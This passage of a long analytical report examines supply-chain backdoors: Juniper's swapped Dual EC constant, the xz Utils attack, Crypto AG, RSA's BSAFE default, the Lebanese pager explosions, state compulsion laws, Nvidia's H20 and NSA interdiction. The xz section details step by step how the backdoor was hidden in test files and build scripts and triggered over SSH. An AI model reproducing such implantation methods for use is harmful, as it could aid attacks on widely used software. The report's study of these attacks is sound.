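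Sixteen members of Congress complained in a June 2020 letter to Juniper that it had never published the results of its investigation, as Defense One's *Lawmakers want answers on Juniper backdoors* (2020) reported. They also asked why the company had used a different Q, who had generated it and how, according to Law Street Media's *Congress Questions Juniper Networks About Firewall Vulnerability*. In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) confirmed that an attacker had got into an internal network and gained the ability to change the ScreenOS source code. It blamed "a sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" but did not name the nation or explain where its Q came from.

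That silence matters because Juniper could easily have chosen Q safely. Matthew Green pointed out on Cryptography Engineering that deriving Q from the hash of an ordinary English phrase would have shown that nobody had worked backwards from a chosen d. Juniper may have picked a random point whose d nobody has ever known, or somebody may have supplied the point and kept d secret, and nothing in the firmware shows which happened.

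The 2008 changes are just as hard to interpret. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them. Each of the four has a plausible innocent explanation. For instance, preparing nonces in advance speeds up connections, and reusing a counter is common sloppiness. But the attack required all four changes, and they all arrived in the release that introduced Dual EC. This doesn't prove intent, but it is suspicious enough that Juniper should explain it.

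Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gives the fullest account of motives. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Defense Department had insisted on Dual EC and tied some future contracts to it. They said Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, but the company wanted to keep a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. Juniper has confirmed that it added Dual EC "at the request of a customer", according to the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. Juniper would not name the customer.

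Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, they explain only why Juniper used the algorithm, not why its product had a different Q from the standard's. If the NSA knew the secret behind the standard's Q, it gained nothing from a product with a different one, unless it also helped choose that Q. The lawmakers in Lynch's group asked the NSA about this directly. Bloomberg reported later that year that the agency had refused to answer Senator Ron Wyden's questions about its reported role. The NSA had told his staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report, but later said it couldn't find the report.

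Bloomberg attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters saw. By this account, the hackers stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012, then returned shortly afterwards and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but took them for unrelated thefts of trade secrets. It asked Mandiant to investigate after the 2015 discovery. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

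An internal document is better evidence than talk, but this attribution is still much weaker than that of SolarWinds, which governments made publicly. The sources also disagree about when the hackers added the login backdoor. Bloomberg says 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013, and Rapid7 dated it to late 2013. Bloomberg may have the year wrong, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about whether one group planted both backdoors, especially since Juniper's advisory, as quoted by CERT/CC, describes the two flaws as independent.

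Early press reports, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Researchers Solve Juniper Backdoor Mystery; Signs Point to NSA*, listed the NSA and its partners as possible culprits alongside Russia and China, although unnamed US officials said they did not believe American intelligence was responsible. According to a 2020 Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Juniper told Congress that a national government had converted the NSA's mechanism to its own use. Juniper's letter of July 2020 says that the use of Dual EC "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion, and does not go as far as the account Reuters reported.

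That claim is probably true of how the hackers got into Juniper's network, but it is misleading about what they could do once inside. The product already contained Dual EC and the leak, so the hackers only had to replace one constant to expose customers' traffic.

### Whether a backdoor can be kept to one party

Intelligence agencies call a weakness that only they can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual EC comes close to this, unlike the login password, which anyone could use after Fox-IT found it. Years of public study have not produced a practical way to calculate the d behind the standard's Q. If the NSA has d, it may still be the only one that does.

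Supporters within the agencies say such access has helped them collect vital intelligence abroad, including terrorists' communications, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020). After Snowden's leaks, the NSA wrote new rules to make exposure and compromise less likely. It would not tell Wyden what the rules were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have prevented a case like Juniper's.

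Earlier debates about government access focused on the danger that someone would steal the secret key. Checkoway and colleagues also consider this a major difficulty, but they add that an intruder may not need to steal the key. At Juniper, the intruder could instead replace the public constant that matched it. They think anyone who proposes a new government access system should have to show that an intruder could not take it over in this way. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union went further, telling Bloomberg that no backdoor exists that only the US government can exploit.

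One could reasonably object that someone who can rewrite a company's source code can plant his own backdoor, whether or not a government got there first. The login password took little code, and it too went unnoticed for at least two years. Checkoway and colleagues reply that adding a secret decryption capability to a product without one usually takes a series of extensive changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice. This seems right for silent eavesdropping. An intruder who uses a password has to connect to each firewall and then delete the log entry this leaves, whereas someone who holds d can be elsewhere on the network and read recorded traffic.

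Granick's claim is too broad for the evidence, because nobody has shown that any government held the key to Juniper's original Q. A narrower version is harder to dispute. However well an agency guards the key to a backdoor in a commercial product, it still depends on the vendor to protect the source code and the servers that prepare each release. Juniper failed to protect them and shipped the intruder's constant for more than three years. If an agency did hold the old key, it would have found that the key no longer worked on updated devices, and it could hardly have told Juniper why without admitting that the backdoor existed.

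## xz utils: a backdoor planted by a trusted maintainer

Whoever planted the backdoor in xz Utils, a free package for compressing files, gained the ability to change its source code by volunteering for the project, without having to break into a network as the intruder at Juniper did. Over more than two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan became one of the project's two maintainers. In February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor that could have let him run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. A Microsoft engineer exposed the backdoor five weeks later, after noticing that his logins were slow.

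Almost every Linux distribution includes xz Utils. A distribution is a complete operating system that a group such as Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu assembles from thousands of programs. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, had maintained xz Utils without pay since 2009.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

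*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, or proposed change, to 29 October 2021. The patch added a harmless settings file for text editors. Jia Tan then sent more small fixes, and Collin began accepting them early in 2022.

That April, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's latest patch was still pending. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," he wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role.

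The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and the project needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

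Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, studied the project's emails and GitHub records and found other accounts with similarly narrow activity, but no direct link between them and Jia Tan. The pressure may have mattered less than it seems, because Collin was already considering a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest emails arrived. *Closing the Chain* (2025) classifies the steps of the attack with MITRE's catalogue and adds a new label for the pressure.

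By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Przymus and Durieux date his first release to that December, while Cox dates it to March 2023. He then arranged to receive bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source code, and later switched off its testing of a feature the backdoor would need. In January 2024 he moved the project's website to GitHub, which gave him control of it. Collin (2024) writes in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan never had access to Collin's own server.

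Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was useful. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by him across several projects. Przymus and Durieux found that most of his contributions to xz were documentation and translation, and that only eight of his commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious. He seems to have used grammar checkers and automatic translation to find easy things to improve. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make a reputation like his even easier to build.

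### How the backdoor worked

Jia Tan targeted the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. It runs with full administrator rights and does not itself use xz. But Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and some other distributions modify it to send a readiness signal to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The modified server loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma, the compression library in xz Utils. Any code in liblzma therefore ran inside the SSH server.

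Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, first described the mechanism publicly, and other researchers filled in what happened at login:

1. Jia Tan hid the backdoor, in scrambled form, in two files in the project's test folder. Compression libraries need odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's notes already said that many of its test files had no readable source.
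2. He altered a build script called build-to-host.m4, but only in the release archive, the file that distributions download to build each new version. The altered script was not in the public repository.
3. When someone built xz from the archive, the script checked that the machine was running Linux on an ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, with the usual GNU tools. It also checked that the build was producing a Debian or Red Hat-style package. If any check failed, it left the build alone. Freund thinks the package check was there to hinder investigators, who might build the library by hand.
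4. If the checks succeeded, the script unscrambled the test files. It repeatedly skipped 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, swapped byte values and decompressed the result. This produced a piece of compiled code, which the script added to liblzma.
5. The backdoor took control through ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose the fastest version of a function for the processor while a program is starting. At that moment the program's table of function addresses can still be changed. The backdoor redirected RSA_public_decrypt, a function that the SSH server uses to check login keys, to its own code.
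6. When someone tried to log in, the backdoor examined a number that the visitor's computer had sent as part of its key. If the number contained a command signed with the attacker's private key, the server ran the command before checking the login. Otherwise the login continued normally.

An account called Hans Jansen contributed the ifunc support in June 2023, then reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the infected version. That request suggests the earlier contribution may not have been an honest attempt to speed up the library.

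The backdoor held only the matching public key, so people who took it apart could recognise a valid command but not create one.

### The gap between the repository and the archive

A programmer inspecting xz would normally have read the repository, where they could have found two strange test files. Collin says these files are harmless without the code that activated the backdoor, and that this code was never in the repository. Release archives often contain extra scripts generated by the build tools, so a file that appears only in the archive is not suspicious in itself.

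The SolarWinds attackers also kept their change out of the repository, but they made it on a private build server. Jia Tan's altered script was on a public website, where anyone could have compared it with the standard version, though nobody is known to have done so before Freund.

Jia Tan signed both infected archives with his own key, as an authorised maintainer is expected to. Reproducible builds, which allow the kind of comparison SolarWinds now makes, would have matched if they had all started from the same infected archive.

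*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes catalogues of software that several people have reviewed, with a public log of signatures. The log would have recorded Jia Tan's signatures as genuine. A second reviewer might have helped if that person had examined the archive and was not another fake account. But xz already had a second maintainer, Collin, and he is recorded as committing a change by Jia Tan in late February 2024 that contained a tiny typing error. The error disabled xz's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Cox thinks Collin probably missed it, and Jia Tan's purpose in making the change is still unclear.

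### How Freund found it

Andres Freund works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. He was using Debian's unstable version, which receives new software first, when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time. Even a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He recalled on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) that his measuring tool could not identify the code using most of that time, although it should have been able to. He didn't think of a backdoor at first.

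The backdoor was slow because it searched long lists of function names in memory. To hinder investigation, it stayed inactive in ordinary terminal sessions and under some debugging tools, so the delay disappeared when Freund started the SSH server by hand.

An earlier warning came on 4 March, when Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the function where the backdoor started. Jia Tan first published a false fix. He then replaced the test files with new ones containing a corrected backdoor, claiming he had regenerated the files so that others could reproduce them. He released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Freund, who had also seen Valgrind errors, eventually connected them with the slow logins. He told Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

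### How far it spread, and what it could have reached

The infected versions were 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and 5.6.1. They reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* also lists openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution that people use as an everyday system. No major distribution had put the infected versions in a stable release. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make the systemd modification to their SSH servers, so the backdoor could not reach those servers.

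Przymus and Durieux knew of no attack that used the backdoor. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found it in at least 35 Linux container images on Docker Hub. Debian declined to remove its infected images, saying they were old development builds that nobody should use.

Jia Tan had been trying to get the new version adopted quickly. He began emailing a Fedora developer on 27 February and asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 on the day that Freund alerted Debian. King reported in *Chinese Government official's son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies* that the security researcher Will Dormann thought the new version could easily have reached Ubuntu 24.04. That is a long-term version of Ubuntu, which organisations run for years.

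If it had, Jia Tan could have taken full control of any server with the backdoor that accepted SSH connections from the internet. Akamai judged in *XZ Utilsバックドア* (2024) that the result would have been far bigger than SolarWinds. From an exposed server, he could also have used the same key on every infected machine he could reach inside the network. At an AI developer, those machines might include the servers that store model weights.

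Some estimates of the danger were still too broad. The backdoor needed a modified SSH server, so counting all 30,000 packages that used xz overstates the number of ways in. King wrote that more than 350 Australian government agencies used a web system containing xz, but the department that runs the system said it did not have the affected packages installed.

The route was also about to close. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks this would have defeated the attack. But distributions that had already settled on an older systemd would have stayed exposed, so Jia Tan had good reason to hurry.

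### Who Jia Tan might have been

No government has publicly blamed a state for the backdoor, but many analysts suspect one because of the attacker's patience and skill. Schneier (2024) wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that both the code and the way it got into the project "scream nation-state operation". Akamai's researchers said operations this long are typical of state-backed groups, though they could not say which state.

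The cost alone does not show that a state was responsible. Suppose two engineers, each costing $150,000 a year, worked on it full time for two and a half years. The total would be $750,000, which is within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for one operation by a crime syndicate. The stronger argument for a state is that few criminals would spend so long on a plan that might never earn anything. A state therefore seems the most likely explanation, but this does little to identify which one. In Security Conversations' *Costin Raiu joins the XZ Utils backdoor investigation* (2024), the malware researcher Costin Raiu named three main suspects: North Korea's Lazarus, China's APT41 and Russia's APT29.

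Time stamps reveal little about where Jia Tan worked. Jia Tan's commits normally carry the time zone of China, Singapore and Western Australia, but a few carry that of eastern Europe, which some people took for slips. Colomar (2024) examined those few and described them as misleading. In one, Jia Tan committed Collin's work, and the time matches Collin's to the second, which suggests that software copied it. The remaining commits are consistent with someone in East Asia, or with someone anywhere who set their computer's clock to that zone.

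King reported that a Chinese citizen, said to be a senior official's son, had claimed responsibility in a private chat. The messages date from 48 hours after Freund's disclosure, when it was already public that the attack involved SSH and open-source code. The man could have proved his claim by signing a message with the private key, but nothing King published suggests that he did. Australia's cyber intelligence agency commented but did not name a state. In *Half a Second*, Mastronardi (2026) still describes the person behind the attack as unidentified.

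### Whether openness caught the backdoor

Open code made the investigation much faster. Freund could compare the archive with the repository, trace the program on his own machine and publish everything without a vendor's permission. Debian went back to a safe version on the day he reported the problem. FireEye's analysts had to investigate Orion without its source code.

But nobody found the xz backdoor by reading the code. The altered script was public for 33 days, and people at several distributions packaged the archive without noticing the change. Freund started looking because the backdoor caused a delay, which a more skilled attacker might have avoided. Openness also helped the attacker, since a stranger could earn authority over the project without anyone meeting him or checking his name.

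Schneier believes that other operations of this kind have succeeded. If the chance of catching one were one in four, about three would go unnoticed for every one caught, while at nine in ten hardly any would. Nobody knows the actual chance, but the luck involved in this case suggests that detection isn't close to certain. In April 2024, two open-source foundations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned that strangers had approached JavaScript projects in similar ways.

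### What changed afterwards

Collin reviewed nearly three years of commits, removed the ifunc code and released a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer, and Przymus and Durieux found that the project was more active than before Jia Tan arrived.

On 28 March 2024, Arch Linux began building xz from the repository instead of the archive, which closes the gap between the two that Jia Tan used. A malicious maintainer could still put the whole backdoor in the repository, where more people would have a chance to see it. Debian rebuilt its build machines in case the backdoor had affected them, and Ubuntu delayed the 24.04 beta by a week to rebuild all its packages.

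By 2025, according to Przymus and Durieux, OpenSSH's developers were looking for a way to make the distributions' systemd modification unnecessary. The developers of Autoconf, a tool that generates build scripts, were adding checks for errors in small test programs, the kind of error that had disabled Landlock. Volunteers had written a scanner for backdoors in distribution packages. Przymus and Durieux also list background checks on new maintainers as an emerging practice. A check on Jia Tan would have found almost no history, but many honest volunteers also use pseudonyms.

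Money has been slower to reach projects like xz. Mastronardi wrote in July 2026 that investment in open source was growing and that large companies pay most Linux kernel developers, but that many small projects were still left out. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, but Finland's fundraising law bars him from taking money from people who live in Finland.

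## Vendors that intelligence services own, pay or compel

Whoever planted the xz backdoor had to win a volunteer's trust, and the SolarWinds attackers had to hide from the company's own programmers. An intelligence service can avoid both problems if the vendor cooperates. It can own the vendor, pay it to make a particular design choice, or legally compel it to help. A buyer may learn of secret ownership from company records or a former employee, but the only visible sign of a payment may be an odd default setting. Legal orders are usually secret, but the laws behind them are public, so a buyer can at least learn what a government can demand.

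### Crypto AG: a company owned by its customers' eavesdroppers

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments and armies. Its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, worked with American intelligence long before he sold the company. The National Security Archive (2020) describes a "gentlemen's understanding" that grew out of a 1951 meeting between Hagelin and the American codebreaker William Friedman. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on internal documents of the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, dates a written agreement to 1960. The CIA paid Hagelin to keep his secure machines away from certain countries. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, each taking half.

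The CIA and the BND hid the purchase behind several layers of owners. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and the holding company belonged to whoever held its bearer shares, which do not name their owner. The Liechtenstein law firm that acted as owner on paper believed it was working for a German trust company. The trust company believed it was working for a West German government property office, which was a cover for the BND. The BND then passed half the shares to the CIA without telling any of these intermediaries. If anyone asked too many questions, the engineering company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG, could pose as the owner.

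Crypto AG's customers included Iran, India, Egypt and Argentina. Dark Reading's *CIA's Secret Ownership of Crypto AG Enabled Extensive Espionage* puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* gives more than 60. The two figures may cover different periods.

### How the machines were weakened

The early machines were mechanical, and some were secure only with the right settings. In the 1960s the CIA and the NSA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different advice on using the machines securely. The later machines were electronic, and the NSA designed their encryption.

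An electronic machine of this kind generates a long stream of random-looking bits, k, and combines it with the message m to produce the coded text c:

c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver's machine has the same secret key, so it generates the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper who correctly guesses part of a message, such as a standard greeting, can calculate that part of the stream as c ⊕ m. The encryption is secure only if this doesn't help him find the rest.

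Crypto AG's machines made their streams with shift registers. A shift register is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step, and a fixed rule calculates the new bit from some of the old ones. Suppose the register has four bits and each new bit is the third-last ⊕ the fourth-last. Starting from 1000, it produces 100010011010111 and then repeats. The stream looks irregular, but anyone who knows the rule can predict all of it from four consecutive bits, and eight are enough to work out the rule too. Designers combine longer registers in complicated ways to prevent this. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA's Peter Jenks found a design whose output looked random but which the agency could still break.

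Most of the machines therefore used encryption just weak enough that someone who knew the design and had a large computer could break it. They contained no hidden transmitter or secret password. One exception, the CSE-280 voice encryptor, hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission.

The two services had agreed to let Sweden, Switzerland and NATO members buy secure versions. But the NSA kept removing countries from that list, and by the late 1980s its targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Belgium. By about 1980, the NSA could read 96 percent of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines. That figure seems to come from the CIA's own history, so it may overstate the operation's success.

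### Why customers kept buying

Several customers did find weaknesses. By 1976, the Italians and Egyptians had discovered one in a machine called the H-460. In February 1979, Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the company's best-selling HC-500 series. The NSA designed replacement chips that stopped this attack, but messages could still be read with more computing power. The Argentine navy found the same flaw that June and accepted the company's offer of the new chips.

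After the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina learned that its enemies had read its communications. Crypto AG sent its chief mathematician, Kjell Ove Widman, who was secretly working with the CIA and BND. He blamed the older voice scramblers and insisted that nobody had broken the HC-500 machines, and Argentina remained a customer. Argentina's experts could recognise a flaw, but they couldn't tell whether it was deliberate, and they relied on the same company to repair it.

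Doubts about Crypto AG became public after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of its salesmen, in 1992. The BND sold its share of the company to the CIA soon afterwards. Michael Grupe, then the chief executive, called later press reports of NSA involvement "pure invention" and blamed them on disgruntled employees.

The CIA's ownership of Crypto AG is no longer in serious doubt. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, accepts the CIA's internal history as authentic but finds errors in its account of Switzerland. The committee also found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993 and had used weaknesses in the company's encryption devices to read other countries' messages.

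### The pagers that exploded in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. More than 30 people died, including children, and around 3,000 were injured. That November a spokesman for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

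The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said that BAC Consulting, a small firm in Budapest, had made them under licence, but the Hungarian government said BAC had no factory in Hungary. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers briefed on the operation, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies hid the people behind it.

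Reuters later reported that the battery held a thin sheet of plastic explosive, about six grams, between two ordinary cells, and a detonator with no metal parts that an X-ray would not reveal. Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing. The planners had also created web pages and online shops for the battery so that it would look like a normal product to anyone who searched for it.

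Crypto AG was a real manufacturer with unsuspecting staff and decades of sales, while BAC only had to convince one customer. The people behind BAC controlled what went into the devices, so they did not have to divert another company's shipment. With only one customer, they also did not have to select targets from thousands, but this did not protect bystanders who were near a pager when it exploded.

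Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, so a security measure created the opening for the attack. Checking the supplier's documents would probably not have helped, since the attack's planners had written them. The operation would have been much harder if Hezbollah had bought ordinary pagers in small batches from shops that did not know who was buying, or had taken a few of the batteries apart.

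### RSA: a reported payment for a default setting

RSA, an American security company, sold a toolkit called BSAFE that other companies used to add encryption to their products. In *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to the part of the story quoted in Reason's *NSA Arranged Secret Contract with Computer Security Firm*, BSAFE would by default use Dual EC, the random number generator behind Juniper's VPN backdoor, under the deal.

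A default matters because many programmers never change it. The $10 million price was low for a default that would end up in so many products, but it was a large sum for the division that made BSAFE. Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard* gives the division's revenue as $27.5 million, so the payment equaled about 36 percent of it.

In a statement that GeekWire reproduced, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to include "a known flawed random number generator". The denial doesn't rule out that the NSA paid RSA to use a generator that RSA believed was sound. RSA said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a "trusted role" in improving encryption, but Tom's Guide dates both the contract and the choice of Dual EC as the default to 2006.

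RSA's explanation is believable for 2004, when few people outside the NSA had reason to suspect Dual EC. It is much less believable after 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned about it. As Princeton CITP points out, RSA kept the default until NIST withdrew support for the standard in September 2013. The contract is less certain than the CIA's purchase of Crypto AG, because the reporting on it rests on two anonymous sources.

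The Snowden documents support the general claim that the NSA tried to influence vendors' products. A budget request published in September 2013 describes the SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost about $250 million a year and aimed to influence the designs of commercial products, sometimes with the companies' cooperation. Its goals included putting weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. The published pages do not name the companies, so they do not show that RSA was one of them.

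Separate support comes from a fact sheet that the Swiss defence ministry gave GPDel in 2007. It stated that many makers of encryption devices deliberately built in weaknesses for certain customers, and it attributed the practice to the intelligence services of the United States and some of its allies.

A buyer who suspects that someone paid for a default setting can sometimes change it. BSAFE included other generators, so a programmer who distrusted Dual EC could have selected one of those. But someone first had to look at the setting, and Dual EC would have passed a test of whether BSAFE followed the NIST standard.

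### What governments can order a vendor to do

A government can also compel a company to help without buying or paying it. The American, British and Chinese laws that allow this differ in whom they cover and how precisely they define what a company must do.

| Law | Who can receive an order | What it can require | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Companies that carry or store communications; in 2024 Congress added many others with access to the equipment | Information, facilities and help needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad | A secret court approves the programme's rules, and a company can challenge an order there |
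| United Kingdom: technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators, a term that covers online services and some foreign companies | A standing ability to provide data, including by removing encryption the company has applied | A judicial commissioner approves the notice, and the company can ask for a review |
| China: National Intelligence Law of 2017 | Every organisation and citizen | Support, assistance and cooperation with intelligence work, and secrecy about it | The law requires no independent approval |

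The Snowden documents showed that the NSA used section 702 to collect data from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other large companies. The 2024 version of the law was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Collecting data from a service is different from changing a product, and it is unclear how far American courts can compel companies to change their products. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order under a 1789 law requiring Apple to write and sign special software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. No higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

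Britain has gone further in at least one known case. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new notice covering only British users. The public knows about this case because of leaks, so it is weak evidence of how often the government issues such notices.

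No public case shows China using the 2017 law to make a company put a backdoor in a product. Lawyers hired by the telecoms company Huawei argued that the law does not let the state demand one. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse, and he doubted that any court would protect a company that did. Clarke has the better argument, because a right to refuse does little for a company if no independent court will enforce it. A more specific Chinese rule, from 2021, requires vendors to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, which could give the state time to exploit a flaw before customers can fix it.

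A customer can protect stored data from a legal order by encrypting it with keys that the vendor never receives, because the vendor then has nothing readable to hand over. This protection fails if the vendor also supplies the encryption software and a government can make the vendor ship an altered update.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The American government had stopped its sale in April and agreed in July to allow it again. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

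Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against adding any in a blog post, saying hackers would find and use them.

The regulator also pointed to proposals in the US Congress. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, in order to detect smuggling. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server of known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

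d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

A reply within 8 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, he would have to extract the key and put it in a device near the server.

A check like this does not let anyone switch the chip off or read its data, so it isn't the kind of backdoor Nvidia denied. But a Chinese buyer would have trouble confirming that the chip did nothing more. The circuit is too complex to inspect fully, and Nvidia signs the firmware, which a later update can change.

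Both sides had commercial motives, since Nvidia wanted to sell the H20 and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Without evidence of a backdoor, the accusation remains unproven. Nvidia's denial is not enough to rule one out, because Crypto AG's false denial was just as firm.

### Why audits do not catch a hostile vendor

An ordinary security audit checks whether outsiders could break into a vendor and whether its staff follow the company's procedures. Crypto AG could have passed such an audit, because its engineers built the machines according to approved designs and the weaknesses were in those designs. Strong factory security would even have helped the CIA keep its secret from rival services.

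The vendor also chooses which version of a product an auditor gets to test. GPDel concluded that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, so every test they ran on their own equipment gave a reassuring and correct result. An Iranian official who relied on the Swiss experience would have wrongly concluded that his own machines were secure.

Even with a specific tip, a capable government could not determine whether Crypto AG's machines had been tampered with. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it weaken machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office did not obtain a suitable foreign machine until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation.

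The police investigated again in 1994, questioning Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money. The Swiss foreign intelligence service already knew who the owners were, but told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company.

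The committee proposes that governments keep enough cryptographic expertise to test equipment and influence its design, and that they buy from domestic companies with proven domestic owners. The case for expertise is convincing, because Swiss specialists found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device. The advice to buy domestically is less convincing, because the committee also found that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal government. Buying from a domestic vendor limits which governments can compel it, but does not reveal who owns or pays it.

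Most buyers have no codebreakers of their own, but they can encrypt the same traffic twice, using separate keys and products from countries that are unlikely to cooperate with each other. An eavesdropper with a backdoor in one product would still have to break the other. This doesn't work for a processor, which normally needs the data in readable form to process it.

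## Hardware intercepted in transit and implants in firmware

An intelligence service that does not control a vendor can still tamper with the vendor's equipment on its way to the buyer. In this practice, called interdiction, the service diverts a shipment, alters the equipment and sends it on. The clearest account is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article leaked by Edward Snowden.

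### How the NSA altered equipment in transit

The NSA intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and took them to a secret location. Staff from its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, carefully opened the boxes and installed a beacon, an implant that contacts NSA servers once the device is running. They repacked the devices and sent them on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote in a May 2014 article that the agency also applied a factory seal, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*.

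Greenwald's version mentioned one successful operation without naming the target. The fuller version that Der Spiegel published in January 2015 showed that the equipment had gone to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for use in the country's internet backbone. The beacon first made contact after several months. NSA staff then explored the network and learned that Syria's mobile phone system ran over the same backbone. They began collecting records of who was calling whom and from where. This led them to other mobile networks in the region and to a switch that gave them the content of the calls.

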